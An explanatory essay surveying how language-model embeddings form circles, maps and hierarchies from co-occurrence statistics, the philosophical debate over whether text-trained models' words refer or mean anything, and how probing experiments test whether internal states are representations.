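The two patterns with eigenvalue 0.9 are a cosine and a sine wave with one cycle per year, sampled once each season. They are the same wave with different starting dates. Their eigenvalues must be equal because shifting every season forward by one leaves the table unchanged.

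To get a season's coordinates, scale each pattern to length 1 and multiply it by the square root of its eigenvalue. For the yearly waves, that gives √0.9 / √2, or about 0.67. Winter lands at (0.67, 0), spring at (0, 0.67), summer at (−0.67, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.67), so the seasons lie on a circle in calendar order. The pattern with eigenvalue 1.9 gives all four seasons the same coordinate, so it doesn't distinguish them. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.27 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into the shape of a potato chip.

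Months work the same way, with more waves: one cycle per year, two cycles, three and so on. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, the size of the wave with *n* cycles is roughly proportional to

*a_n* = √( 2σ / (1 + π²*n*²σ²) )

where σ measures how slowly it falls off, in units of half a year. With σ = 1, the wave with two cycles is about half as large as the wave with one. The slowest waves are always the largest, which is why a plot of the months' two main components shows a circle. Karkada and colleagues found it in word vectors built from English Wikipedia and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

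### From calendars to maps

Years don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve instead of a circle, with ripples from the faster waves. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, argue that cosine similarity can encode distance along such curves. It may therefore be more reliable for comparing dates than for comparing opposites.

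Places need waves in two dimensions. Karkada and colleagues made up a table for the 48 contiguous US states in which co-occurrence depended only on the distance between the states' centers, and compared its main components with those of real vectors. The components of word vectors, of a text-embedding model and of Gemma all resembled the invented ones, with values that changed slowly across the country. (In Gemma they first had to set aside a component that mostly picked out states with two-token names, such as New York.)

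This explains how a linear probe can recover longitude from vectors even though no single entry is longitude. The slowest wave completes about half a cycle from coast to coast, so it rises steadily across the country and already approximates longitude fairly well. Adding faster waves in the right proportions brings the sum closer to a straight line. Karkada and colleagues proved that with *r* components the squared error shrinks at least as fast as 1/*r* for a timeline and 1/√*r* for a map. The proof assumes evenly spaced points. Real cities are not evenly spaced, so for them the support comes from the comparison with the states.

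The shapes are distorted where the text departs from the symmetry. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about them. "May" sits off the circle of months because it is also a verb. In Gemma, putting "The month of the year is" before the word largely corrects this. A fixed word vector can't be corrected this way because it is the same in every context.

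### Cutting the months apart

The months still form a circle in the right order when their vectors are computed without the co-occurrences found in sentences like "the shop is closed from January to March". Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting every pair of months in the co-occurrence table to the level expected by chance, although they describe the test as deleting every sentence in which two months appear. They then computed new vectors with 1,000 entries for a vocabulary of 25,000 words.

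The information had come from other words. "Ski" appears more with "December" than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. Karkada and colleagues model this with a hidden variable *t*, the time of year, that raises or lowers the probability of many words at once:

P(*i* | *t*) = P(*i*) (1 + *g*(*t* − *t_i*))

Here *t_i* is the time of year at which word *i* is most common, and *g* is a bump that is highest at zero. Two words that peak at nearby times will occur together more often than chance, whether or not they are months. The eigenvalues of the yearly waves grow with the number of seasonal words, so with thousands of these words, changing the 144 cells for pairs of months has little effect.

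Without compression, the circle would disappear, because vectors with one entry for each word in the vocabulary could reproduce the edited cells almost exactly. With 1,000 entries, the vectors keep only the broad patterns, and January and February end up close together because they have the same relation to skiing.

A follow-up test supports the explanation. Karkada and colleagues built vectors from just the months and ten strongly seasonal words, with pairs of months still occurring together only at chance level, and the months formed a circle again. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from "one" to "seventeen", the months were in no clear order.

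### Trees as well as circles

Months and places vary continuously, but many concepts form a hierarchy. A sparrow is a bird, for example, and a bird is an animal. In 2026, Nava and Wyart extended the explanation to hierarchies. They measured the distance between nouns as the number of steps in WordNet, a database of such "is a" relations, and found that co-occurrence falls roughly exponentially with distance.

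Take the words "bird", "fish", "flower" and "tree", and suppose normalized co-occurrence has the same three values as in the seasons table: 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 within the animals or within the plants, and 0.1 between an animal and a plant. After the constant pattern, the largest eigenmode is (1, 1, −1, −1), with eigenvalue 1.2, and it separates animals from plants. The next two, (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), both have eigenvalue 0.6 and separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The result is a tree because the values follow a classification here, rather than the calendar order that produced a circle for the seasons.

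Nava and Wyart proved that this order, from broad divisions to fine ones, holds for regular branching trees in which co-occurrence falls with distance. They then sampled many small trees of words from WordNet. In both word2vec-style vectors and the output vectors of Gemma 2B (the *u_k* that score each candidate token), the main components matched the prediction much better than after the words were shuffled.

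Nava and Wyart used a table of co-occurrences, with no model, to closely reproduce a geometry that Kiho Park and colleagues had found earlier. In this geometry, the step from a general concept to a more specific one, such as from "animal" to "bird", is nearly at right angles to the vector for the general concept. Park and colleagues explained the geometry by its function, which would be to let a model change the kind of animal without changing whether it is an animal. Nava and Wyart's result weakens that explanation. They think the geometry may be useful to a model but does not arise because it is useful.

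### Does a statistical origin make the map less real?

There are two ways to read these findings. On the deflationary reading, the map is only text statistics. Gurnee and Tegmark had contrasted "superficial statistics" with representations of the real world, and the statistics turned out to be enough to produce a map. On what we could call the inheritance reading, the statistics have this shape because the world does. "Skiing" appears with "January" in text because that is when there is snow in the northern hemisphere, and vectors learned from the text reflect this pattern.

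The deflationary reading explains the map's peculiarities well. Barenholtz found that the words with vectors closest to the names of eastern places included British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", while words like "ucla" and "purdue" were at the western end. These patterns reflect who writes what in English, and a probe can predict longitude from them. This reading also explains why the map is coarse. Guessing the average position of each place's country gives an R² of about 0.96, better than Llama-2's. Within countries, the correlation between Llama-2 7B's decoded positions and the true ones was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude.

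Word vectors did worse still on that measure, at about 0.06, so Llama-2 had learned something more. Part of its advantage comes from identifying which place a name refers to. When Barenholtz used fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, each of which represents one place rather than the words in its name, R² rose to 0.79. The typical error was still 2,450 kilometers, compared with 760 for Llama-2. Barenholtz concludes only that decoding doesn't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

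The inheritance reading explains why the statistics are so orderly, which the deflationary reading leaves unexplained. "Ski", "beach" and "hurricane" have little to do with each other as words, yet how often each appears with each month fits a single order of the months. The hidden variable in Karkada and colleagues' model is the time of year, which is not a piece of text. Vectors trained only on Australian writing would presumably have "ski" on the other side of the circle, next to July, because that is when snow falls in Australia.

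I think the deflationary reading infers too much from the fact that the vectors were learned only from text. A tree ring is only wood, but its width carries information about rainfall because rain affects how trees grow. Vectors learned from co-occurrence can likewise carry information about the world if the world shaped the co-occurrence. That isn't enough to make them representations, though, since a tree ring also carries information and the tree does nothing with it.

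Gurnee and Tegmark cite a 2012 study by Louwerse and Nick Benesh, which found that the text of *The Lord of the Rings* encodes the spatial structure of Middle-earth. If vectors inherit their maps from text, they inherit the layout that writers describe, whether or not it is real.

### Why the shape cannot settle it

On both readings, the world shapes the text and the text shapes the vectors, so both predict the same circles and maps. Some philosophers hold that internal states represent the world partly because their structure corresponds to it, but they generally also require that the system use that correspondence. A plot of the vectors shows the correspondence but not whether the model uses it.

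A model could answer "What month is six months after August?" by going halfway round its circle of months. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B, which has such a circle, instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 into February. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model usually answered with the predicted sum, such as 14 (or sometimes, oddly, 114), and never with a month. Copying the activation for "6+8=" into a month question made the model answer "February". The addition does rely on circles, but their periods, such as 2, 5 and 10, suit decimal numbers rather than calendars. The study covered one model and one type of question, so the circle of months may well have some other use. But its shape alone could not have shown that the model doesn't use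 it here.

There is some evidence that models use spatial information. In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) changed the activations for city names in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. Moving a city's decoded location closer to the true one made the models better at predicting its country, and moving it away made them worse. This answers the objection that the map is only a correlation, but a model that stored only country labels could improve in the same way, because moving Lyon toward its true coordinates also moves it toward "in France".

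Experiments on small scenes described in words avoid that problem, because the objects' names don't determine their positions. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) examines relations such as "above" and "left of" in such scenes, and reports that shifting activations along the decoded directions changed the output as intended in 74 percent of cases. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) also reports effects on the output, but describes the spatial information as fragile and only weakly integrated into the models' decisions.

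Marcus describes a more direct test of the world map, suggested by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. A researcher would ask the model how far a city that the probe puts in the middle of the Atlantic is from a city in the right place. If the answer is wrong by the amount that the misplacement predicts, the model is using the map. Davis bet heavily that the model would not be using it. A correct answer would be harder to interpret, because the misplacement might be the probe's mistake and not the model's. To rule that out, the researcher would have to move the city within the activations and check whether the distances the model gives to many other cities changed to match.

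## Whether a system trained only on text can produce meaningful words

Changing a city's position in a model's activations could show whether the model uses its map, but not whether the word "Lyon" in its output refers to the city. The word might refer to the city, as it would in a letter from a friend, or it might refer to nothing, like cracks in a pavement that happen to spell "Lyon". The skeptical case draws heavily on two thought experiments, one about a dictionary and one about an octopus.

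### Learning a language from its own dictionary

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition would lead the learner only to more Chinese words, never to the things they name. Someone who already speaks English might still learn the language by guessing which symbols behave like familiar words, as codebreakers have done with dead languages. A learner with no first language would have nothing to match the symbols to. Harnad called the question of how symbols could connect to things the symbol grounding problem.

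Harnad's own answer was that only some words need direct contact with the world. A child who can recognize horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from the phrase "a horse with stripes". Millière and Buckner compare a text-only model to the dictionary learner, because it can master which tokens follow which without, apparently, ever connecting one to a thing. It has no "horse" or "stripes" to start from. (The same question about a model's vectors goes by the name of the vector grounding problem.)

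### The octopus on the cable

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the problem to language models in a thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns which replies tend to follow which messages. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

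The octopus gets through the small talk. Then A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, and later asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would fail at this point, because it has no idea what "coconut" or "bear" stands for. The argument behind the story is short:

1. Meaning relates form (the marks or sounds of a language) to something outside language.
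2. The training data of a text-only model contain only form.
3. So the model cannot learn meaning from its training data.

For Bender and Koller, the "something outside language" is a communicative intention, or what a speaker wants to get across. They define meaning as a set of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that people can use it to convey. Understanding an utterance means recovering *i* from *e*, but the octopus has only ever received the expressions.

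### The failed prediction and the claim that survives it

Bender and Koller tested GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on the bear message and on simple sums such as "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they argued that no pure language model could do the sums. In 2020, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which had learned only by predicting text, got every two-digit addition in its test right after seeing some worked examples. Chatbots in late 2026 routinely give sensible advice about bears. Millière and Buckner report that language models reliably pass short, controlled Turing tests, and that the leading models match or exceed people on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics.

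The octopus argument has failed as a prediction about performance. Many of the latest chatbots have also learned from images and rewards, so they don't show what text alone can do, but GPT-3 learned from neither. A defender could reply that the octopus overheard only two people, while a model's training text contains a great many accounts of bears and sticks. This reply defends the story, but it also makes the story a poor guide to systems trained on more text.

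Greater fluency doesn't affect the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller held that even during the small talk, A was making sense of messages that had no meaning of their own. By that standard, a more fluent octopus only produces messages that are easier for A to interpret. To judge whether the claim is true, we have to examine its premises.

### Where the premises are weak

The first premise is plausible for "coconut" but less so for some other words. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, point out that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although they have no clear referents. This counts against equating meaning with reference, but it barely weakens Bender and Koller's version, because a speaker who says "justice" still intends to convey something.

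The second premise treats the training data as a file of characters, but the order of those characters carries information about seasons and cities because the world shaped what people wrote. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen 2024) emphasizes that the words also have a history. "Coconut" is in the file because it was typed by people who had handled coconuts or had learned the word from others. The file doesn't contain this history, but the history is still a fact about the file, just as a genuine banknote differs from a perfect forgery only in who printed it.

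The argument also has a gap between its premises and its conclusion. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, observes that a purely syntactic training task yields a purely syntactic model only if syntax can never give rise to semantics, which is the point in dispute. The conclusion also concerns what a model can learn, and Mandelkern and Linzen note that Bender and Koller did not directly consider whether a system without knowledge of meaning could still produce meaningful words. People often produce meaningful words without knowing what they mean. A patient who has heard the word "sarcoidosis" once can tell a friend "I have sarcoidosis", and her statement is true or false even if she has no idea what the disease is.

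### How a name reaches someone who knows nothing

An older theory, associated with Frege and Bertrand Russell, implies that the patient shouldn't be able to do this. On that theory, a name refers to whatever fits the description that speakers associate with it. The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that people refer successfully even when their description is false or they have hardly any description. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (2025), gives the example of Martha, whose only information about Barack Obama is a conspiracy theorist's false claim that he was not born in the United States. If she asks whether Barack Obama is still alive, she is still asking about Obama.

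In Kripke's alternative, someone first attaches a name to a thing, usually in its presence, as parents do with a baby. Other people then pick up the name and pass it on. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to the person who was first given the name, whatever she believes about him. Putnam made a similar case for general words, using Twin Earth and also the example of elms and beeches. Most English speakers cannot tell the two trees apart, but their word "elm" still refers to elms because they use it for whatever the experts call elms.

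Mandelkern and Linzen apply this causal theory to language models. Suppose that ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. A logic student called Luke texts you the same sentence, having read it in the only article he has ever seen about Peano. Kurt Gödel proved the result, so Luke has said something false about Peano, while the ants have said nothing. Luke's knowledge can't explain the difference, because his one substantive belief about Peano is true only of Gödel. On the causal theory, his word refers to Peano because other people have handed it down from Peano's time. If a developer trains a model on the same article, the model gets the word "Peano" through the same chain of speakers.

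Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that the model's word refers. The chain has to be of the right kind, and they think the central question is whether a model belongs to a speech community in the relevant way. As evidence that it does, they point out that models interact with people in fairly ordinary ways. They also describe Izzy, a man whose only contact with the world since birth has been through a text screen, and who has learned to send messages like "Get me out of here!" Most readers would agree that Izzy's words refer, so isolation alone does not prevent reference. But Izzy is a human being who presumably wants to get out, and his wants and intentions may persuade us more than his place in a chain does.

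### The objection from intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that a model's words lack meaning because the model lacks intentions. Their first premise is that words have a literal meaning only if someone produces them with the right intentions. Suppose Sita sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to mean the baseball bat, which would make her statement true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect that most people would still judge what she said to be false. If so, her intention settled what "bat" meant, even though all the evidence available to her audience pointed to the baseball bat.

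They extend the point to every word. Any string of marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages, so something about the speaker has to determine which one she is using. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canada but may be about a car in Britain.

Kripke gives them some support, since he thought that a person who picks up a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, so her new use of the name doesn't refer to Napoleon. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that speakers may need a minimal, implicit intention to use words as their community does, and they leave open whether models have one.

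The second premise is that models have no such intentions. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, these intentions need not be conscious. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and whichever concept leads her to say "bat" determines what the word means. They argue that nothing in a model plays this role, for three main reasons: tokens often don't line up with words, the vector for "bat" is the same in both senses, and every stage of training is only about predicting tokens.

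These reasons are weaker than the case for the first premise. A token's embedding is the same in every sentence, but its activations change with the context. Mandelkern and Linzen cite a 2019 study of BERT in which the activations for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. Training can also go beyond predicting tokens, since post-training can reward correct answers. Whether a model has anything like Sita's two concepts depends on what its activations represent and do.

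Even if Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, chatbots remain useful because readers interpret the output as if a competent speaker had written it. This gives the output what Hattiangadi and Schoubye call ersatz meaning. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the chatbot prints that a bat can, you will take "bat" to mean the animal, since the other reading is obviously false, and you will learn that some mammals can fly.

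### Doing without intentions

Koch grants that language models have no mental states, so they can't intend to use a name as others do. In Kripke's account, that intention ensures that a newcomer uses the name for the same thing as earlier speakers, unlike someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark. A language model's design ensures this instead, because developers build models to use words as the training texts do. Koch adds that a speaker who has acquired a name doesn't have to renew the intention each time she says it. She only has to avoid forming a contrary one, and a system with no intentions can't do that.

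Koch's conclusion covers only the names themselves, and it does not imply that the model refers to anyone by using them. Even so, Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, and argues that the model's outputs get their meaning from its designers' intentions.

Ambiguous words are harder for Koch to explain than "Napoleon", because "bat" has two different past uses and continuity with both doesn't settle which one is meant. Mandelkern and Linzen think the surrounding words can settle it. For example, if "kiwi" refers to the bird in "Kim won't eat the kiwi", the model should also give higher probabilities to the names of other birds in that position. Sita's audience misunderstood her despite having plenty of context, but context may be enough for a system that has no intention for it to conflict with.

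Jessica Pepp goes further in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025) and drops the requirement for people as well. Millière and Buckner report that she draws on cases of involuntary reference and on children's command of language, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass reference along. In a talk, *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp distinguishes between the meaning words get from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them and the meaning they get from the language itself. Human speech has both kinds, and a model's output has only the second. This seems a fair description of the disagreement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye have shown that beliefs and intentions matter to the meaning of human speech, but they need a further argument to show that words have no meaning without them.

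### Photocopies, new sentences and new names

A photocopier has no intentions either, but a photocopied biography of Shakespeare still refers to Shakespeare. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, call this derivative meaning. The copy has it because its words are causally linked to words that an agent wrote, even if the page was copied by accident.

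Models write sentences nobody has written before, so it isn't obvious how those sentences could get their meaning from the training text. Lederman and Mahowald start with a very simple model that draws single words at random from its training text. Each word is a kind of copy and keeps its reference. But if the model happens to produce "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence as a whole isn't meaningful, because the words came together by accident, like letters formed by wind in sand. They next imagine a program that takes real sentences and swaps the names, turning the Shakespeare sentence into "Plato was born in 1564". This new sentence is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of a meaningful sentence.

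Grammar alone isn't enough to make a sentence meaningful, since a program that swaps words of the same grammatical type can produce "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail". Lederman and Mahowald propose that the sentence must also be intelligible, meaning that someone could understand it by the conventions of the language. If a model's new sentences are intelligible because its training text was, they can inherit meaning from that text.

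Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that models respond only to statistical stand-ins for intelligibility. If the people who wrote the training text had spoken English*, a language with the same word patterns as English but very different meanings, training would have produced the same weights and outputs. The model therefore cannot detect which language it has learned. A causal theorist can accept this, because on the causal theory the words of the English* model would refer to different things.

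New names are a more serious problem for the photocopier view. Suppose you ask a chatbot to draw a castle out of keyboard characters and name its towers. It calls the tallest one Old Marrow, and when you ask for a shorter Old Marrow, it redraws the castle with that tower lower. The name at least seems to refer to the tower, but that use can't be traced back to the training text, where nobody had used "Old Marrow" for this tower.

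Lederman and Mahowald find an easy solution if interpretationism is true. On this theory, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behavior is well explained by supposing that it does. The castle conversation would then be some evidence that the chatbot intended "Old Marrow" to name the tower, whether or not it is conscious. But models would then be more than copying devices, and many philosophers think that having an intention takes more than behaving as if you had one. Koch mentions a less demanding possibility, that a model could introduce a name through a description such as "the tallest tower". But it is unclear what would make the model's output an act of naming if the model intends nothing. Pepp suggests that a model might have a more primitive ability to have a particular object "in mind" through processing its inputs and outputs. Something inside the model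 would then have to be about the tower, which mere copying does not require.

### Meaning from the role of a word

Piantadosi and Hill rely not on the chains but on conceptual-role semantics, which holds that a concept gets its meaning from its role in reasoning. The clearest example is "and". Anyone who accepts "it is raining" and "it is cold" may infer "it is raining and it is cold", and anyone who accepts the longer sentence may infer either of the shorter ones. Arguably, these inferences are all there is to the meaning of "and". Since people reason in writing, text contains a great deal of evidence about such roles, and a model could learn them without ever experiencing rain.

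One difficulty is holism. If the meaning of "whale" is its entire role, then a person who believes that whales are fish means something different by "whale" than a biologist does, and also by "fish" and every word connected to it. The two then couldn't disagree about whales, because they would be talking about different things. In a language model, each training update slightly changes how nearly every word behaves, so the meaning of "Paris" would change with every update. A defender can say that only certain inferences count toward meaning, or that two words can share a meaning if their roles are similar, but then has to explain which inferences count or how similar the roles must be.

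The other difficulty is explaining how roles determine truth conditions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare the rules for "and" to an AND gate, an electronic component that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high. The gate computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but it computes "or" if low voltage does, because its output is low whenever at least one input is low. It could also be part of an electrical panel in which the voltages stand for nothing. The pattern of inputs and outputs is the same in all three cases, so something else has to determine what, if anything, the voltages represent.

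Millière and Buckner add that Ned Block, who developed an influential version of the theory, wanted conceptual roles to connect perception with action, and a text-only model has neither in any straightforward sense. It is also unclear whether statistical associations between words amount to inferences, which can be right or wrong. Conceptual roles may well be enough to give "and" its meaning, and perhaps much of the meaning of "perpetual motion machine", but they don't by themselves connect the word "coconut" to coconuts.

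### The combinations that people defend

Søgaard sorts these views by which of two kinds of meaning they attribute to language models. Inferential meaning consists of relations between pieces of text, for example that "she bought a car" implies "she bought a vehicle". Referential meaning connects text to the world, and it might come from a model's internal structure, from outside causes such as the history of its words, or from outside causes that only chatbots have. A view can accept or reject inferential meaning and each of the three sources of reference, which gives 16 possible combinations. Søgaard finds five of these in the literature and adds a sixth.

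| View | Inferential meaning | Reference from internal structure | Reference from outside causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | no | no | no |
| Inference only | yes | no | no |
| Structural match | yes | yes | no |
| Communicative chains | yes | no | yes |
| Chatbots only | yes | no | only after human feedback |
| Søgaard's own | yes | yes | yes |

Søgaard lists Bender and Koller under "syntax only", but suspects that they would accept inferential meaning if pressed, because models are too small to have memorized all the inferences they get right. Piantadosi and Hill accept inferential meaning but not reference, as do Baggio and Murphy in a 2024 reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Mandelkern and Linzen, Koch, and Lederman and Mahowald appeal to communicative chains to explain how models' words could refer. Patrick Butlin, and separately Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, restrict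 reference to models trained with human feedback.

Some evidence for a structural match comes from translation. Word vectors learned separately from two languages form such similar shapes that a program can line them up and extract a bilingual dictionary without any translated examples. This is roughly what Harnad's codebreaker does, but it only connects words to other words. Researchers have also matched word vectors to image vectors and brain recordings. Søgaard calls the result "weak" referential meaning because it links words to other representations of the world, not to the world itself.

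Søgaard challenges the view that only chatbots' words refer by imagining a base model so good at dialogue that post-training changes none of its weights. He considers it absurd that the chatbot's words would then refer while the base model's would not, even though the two models are identical. But the causal theory implies that identical speakers can refer to different things if their words have different histories, so anyone who accepts Putnam's cases has little reason to find this one absurd.

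A better objection is that communicative chains are too permissive. The words of a model that has learned only that capital letters follow full stops trace back to human use just as ChatGPT's do. Lederman and Mahowald's intelligibility condition would exclude this model's sentences, though apparently not its individual words. Søgaard also describes two models that both complete "Benny slams the" with "door", one because of "slams" and the other because of "Benny". The first seems to understand more, and the history of the words can't explain why. That is a good reason to keep understanding separate from reference, since Luke refers to Peano despite understanding very little about him. Søgaard's view allows both sources of reference, with chains suited to proper names and internal structure suited to words like color terms.

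### Words that refer and the states behind them

If the causal theorists are right, a language model's words could refer to things that nothing inside the model represents, as in the photocopier example. Grindrod (2024) defends a close version of this view in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Grindrod doubts that training gives a model's internal states the function of being about the world, but argues that its outputs are still meaningful because they draw on a language that already has meaning.

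Grindrod adapts a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans. The producers of a name deal with its bearer directly and can add to what the community knows about it, while the consumers rely on what the producers have passed on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle", and a language model is a consumer of every name it uses. (Evans also required speakers to intend to take part in the practice of using a name, a condition that Grindrod's version leaves out.)

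In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein set aside the text that models produce and ask whether the models' activations represent anything. The answer would not affect Koch's argument from chains, which already assumes that models have no mental states. It matters more for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who deny that a model giving directions from Jackson Heights, a neighborhood in New York, has any memories about the neighborhood to consult. If experiments found an internal state that represented the neighborhood and guided the directions, that would cast doubt on their second premise.

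## What makes an internal state a representation

Before researchers can look for a state that represents Jackson Heights, they need to know what would count as finding one. Machine-learning papers often call every activation a "representation", and on that usage there is nothing to look for. Philosophers of cognitive science ask for more. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions that many of them accept and turns each into an experiment. The activations at one layer and position represent a feature of the input, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, if:

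- they carry information about the feature (the information condition)
- the system uses that information to perform its task (the use condition)
- an activation can, at least in principle, be wrong about the feature (the error condition)

The information condition has an exact mathematical form. Let *Z* be the feature and *h* the activation. The information that one carries about the other is

I(*Z*; *h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z* | *h*)

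where H(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the feature before you look at the activation and H(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. If half the subjects in a set of sentences are plural, H(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe's expected penalty, −log₂ P(the right label), can never be smaller than H(*Z* | *h*). So if a probe has an average penalty of 0.2 bits on a large set of new sentences, the activations carry at least about 0.8 bits. A bad score proves nothing, because a better probe might exist.

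Information in this sense is a property of the whole range of activations, not of any single one. For example, a traffic light stuck on red carries no information about the traffic, even when red happens to be correct.

### The frog that snaps at bees

When a small dark thing flies past a frog, it triggers a brain state that makes the frog snap. The thing is usually a fly, but sometimes it is a bee. We would like to say that the frog then mistakes the bee for a fly.

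Correlation can't explain why a frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a bee. Suppose the frog's internal state occurs 90 times because of flies and 10 times because of bees. The state then correctly indicates a fly 90 percent of the time and "fly or bee" every time. If a state represents whatever it correlates with best, this one represents "fly or bee", and the frog is never wrong. You can remove any other error the same way, by adding its cause to the list of things the state represents. How the frog uses the state doesn't explain the mistake either, because the frog snaps at both flies and bees.

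Goldstein and Levinstein point out a related problem with the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of information. For Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a fly only if there is one, so a state that represented only the information it carried could never be false. The mathematical definition above is looser, because it allows a state to carry information about flies and still sometimes be wrong.

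Millière and Buckner describe the usual solution, which is to appeal to function. A fuel gauge that is stuck on "full" is wrong because its job is to show how much fuel there is, whatever actually moves the needle. Designers gave the gauge its job. In the frog, evolution did so by selection, and in a language model training might. (Which job training gives to a model's activations is a separate dispute.)

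Not everyone thinks an internal state must be capable of error to count as a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains a system's behavior by itself, so a test for representations can leave error out. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which proposes criteria for beliefs, considers the condition redundant for its purposes. But carrying information that a system uses is not enough to distinguish a representation from a link in a causal chain. The cable between a fuel tank's sensor and the gauge carries information that the gauge uses, but few people would say the cable represents the fuel.

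### Three tests of grammatical number

Millière and Buckner illustrate all three conditions with grammatical number. Training a probe to detect singular or plural tests the information condition, and erasing the information it detects tests the use condition.

Harding adds that the output must get worse in the expected way. Suppose that after "The man with the children" a model gives "is" a probability of 99 percent and "are" 1 percent. If erasing information about grammatical number changes this to 50 percent each, the model was relying on that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 percent and "were" 1 percent, the erasure has damaged something else, since the model still distinguishes singular from plural.

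In *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) found that erasing number information from BERT impaired its verb agreement. They also found that BERT encodes number separately for nouns and for verbs. A single grammatical feature can therefore correspond to two states in a network, and a researcher who erases the wrong one may conclude that the network doesn't use number at all.

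The error condition requires a third experiment. The researcher takes a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly predicts a plural verb, and checks whether the probe also reads "plural". If it does, the researcher shifts the activation toward "singular" and changes nothing else. If the model now predicts a singular verb, it probably made the original mistake because it misrepresented the subject as plural.

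Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues had already done something similar in *Under the Hood* (2018) with an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes a sentence word by word and carries a running state. They fitted probes to predict the verb's number (singular or plural) from that state. Averaged over the words of the sentence, the best probe was right 91 percent of the time when the network went on to prefer the correct verb form, but only 65 percent of the time when it preferred the wrong one. The gap was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun such as "cabinet".

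They then changed the network's state slightly just after the subject, so that the probe's prediction moved toward the right answer, and let the network continue. The share of correct verb forms rose from 78.1 to 85.4 percent. On nonsense sentences, where familiar phrases could not help, it rose from 70.7 to 75.6 percent. After "An official estimate issued in 2003", for example, the network had given "suggest" a slightly higher probability than "suggests", but with the change it gave "suggests" a clearly higher one. Its predictions for the other words barely changed.

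The nudge removed about a third of the errors on ordinary sentences, so the rest either had other causes or needed a stronger nudge. Giulianelli and colleagues also had to nudge the model toward the right answer, which might compensate for a mistake elsewhere in the network. The probe's poor accuracy on the sentences the model got wrong makes misrepresentation the better explanation, but doesn't prove that it caused any particular error.

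### What a good probe score leaves open

A probe can succeed by learning the answers itself. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to map the vector for "walk" to "verb". The probe could have learned any other label for "walk" just as well, so its success shows only that it can recognize the word.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adjective, and relabel the whole text accordingly. Then fit the same kind of probe to the random labels. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

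selectivity = accuracy on real labels − accuracy on random labels

In an invented example, a flexible probe scores 97 percent on real parts of speech and 92 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 5 points. A linear probe scores 96 and 71, for a selectivity of 25. The linear probe is slightly less accurate, but its result is much better evidence because it is bad at memorizing. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes for parts of speech were more selective than flexible ones at similar accuracy. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how few bits it takes to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. A probe that has to memorize every word scores badly on this measure even if it is accurate.

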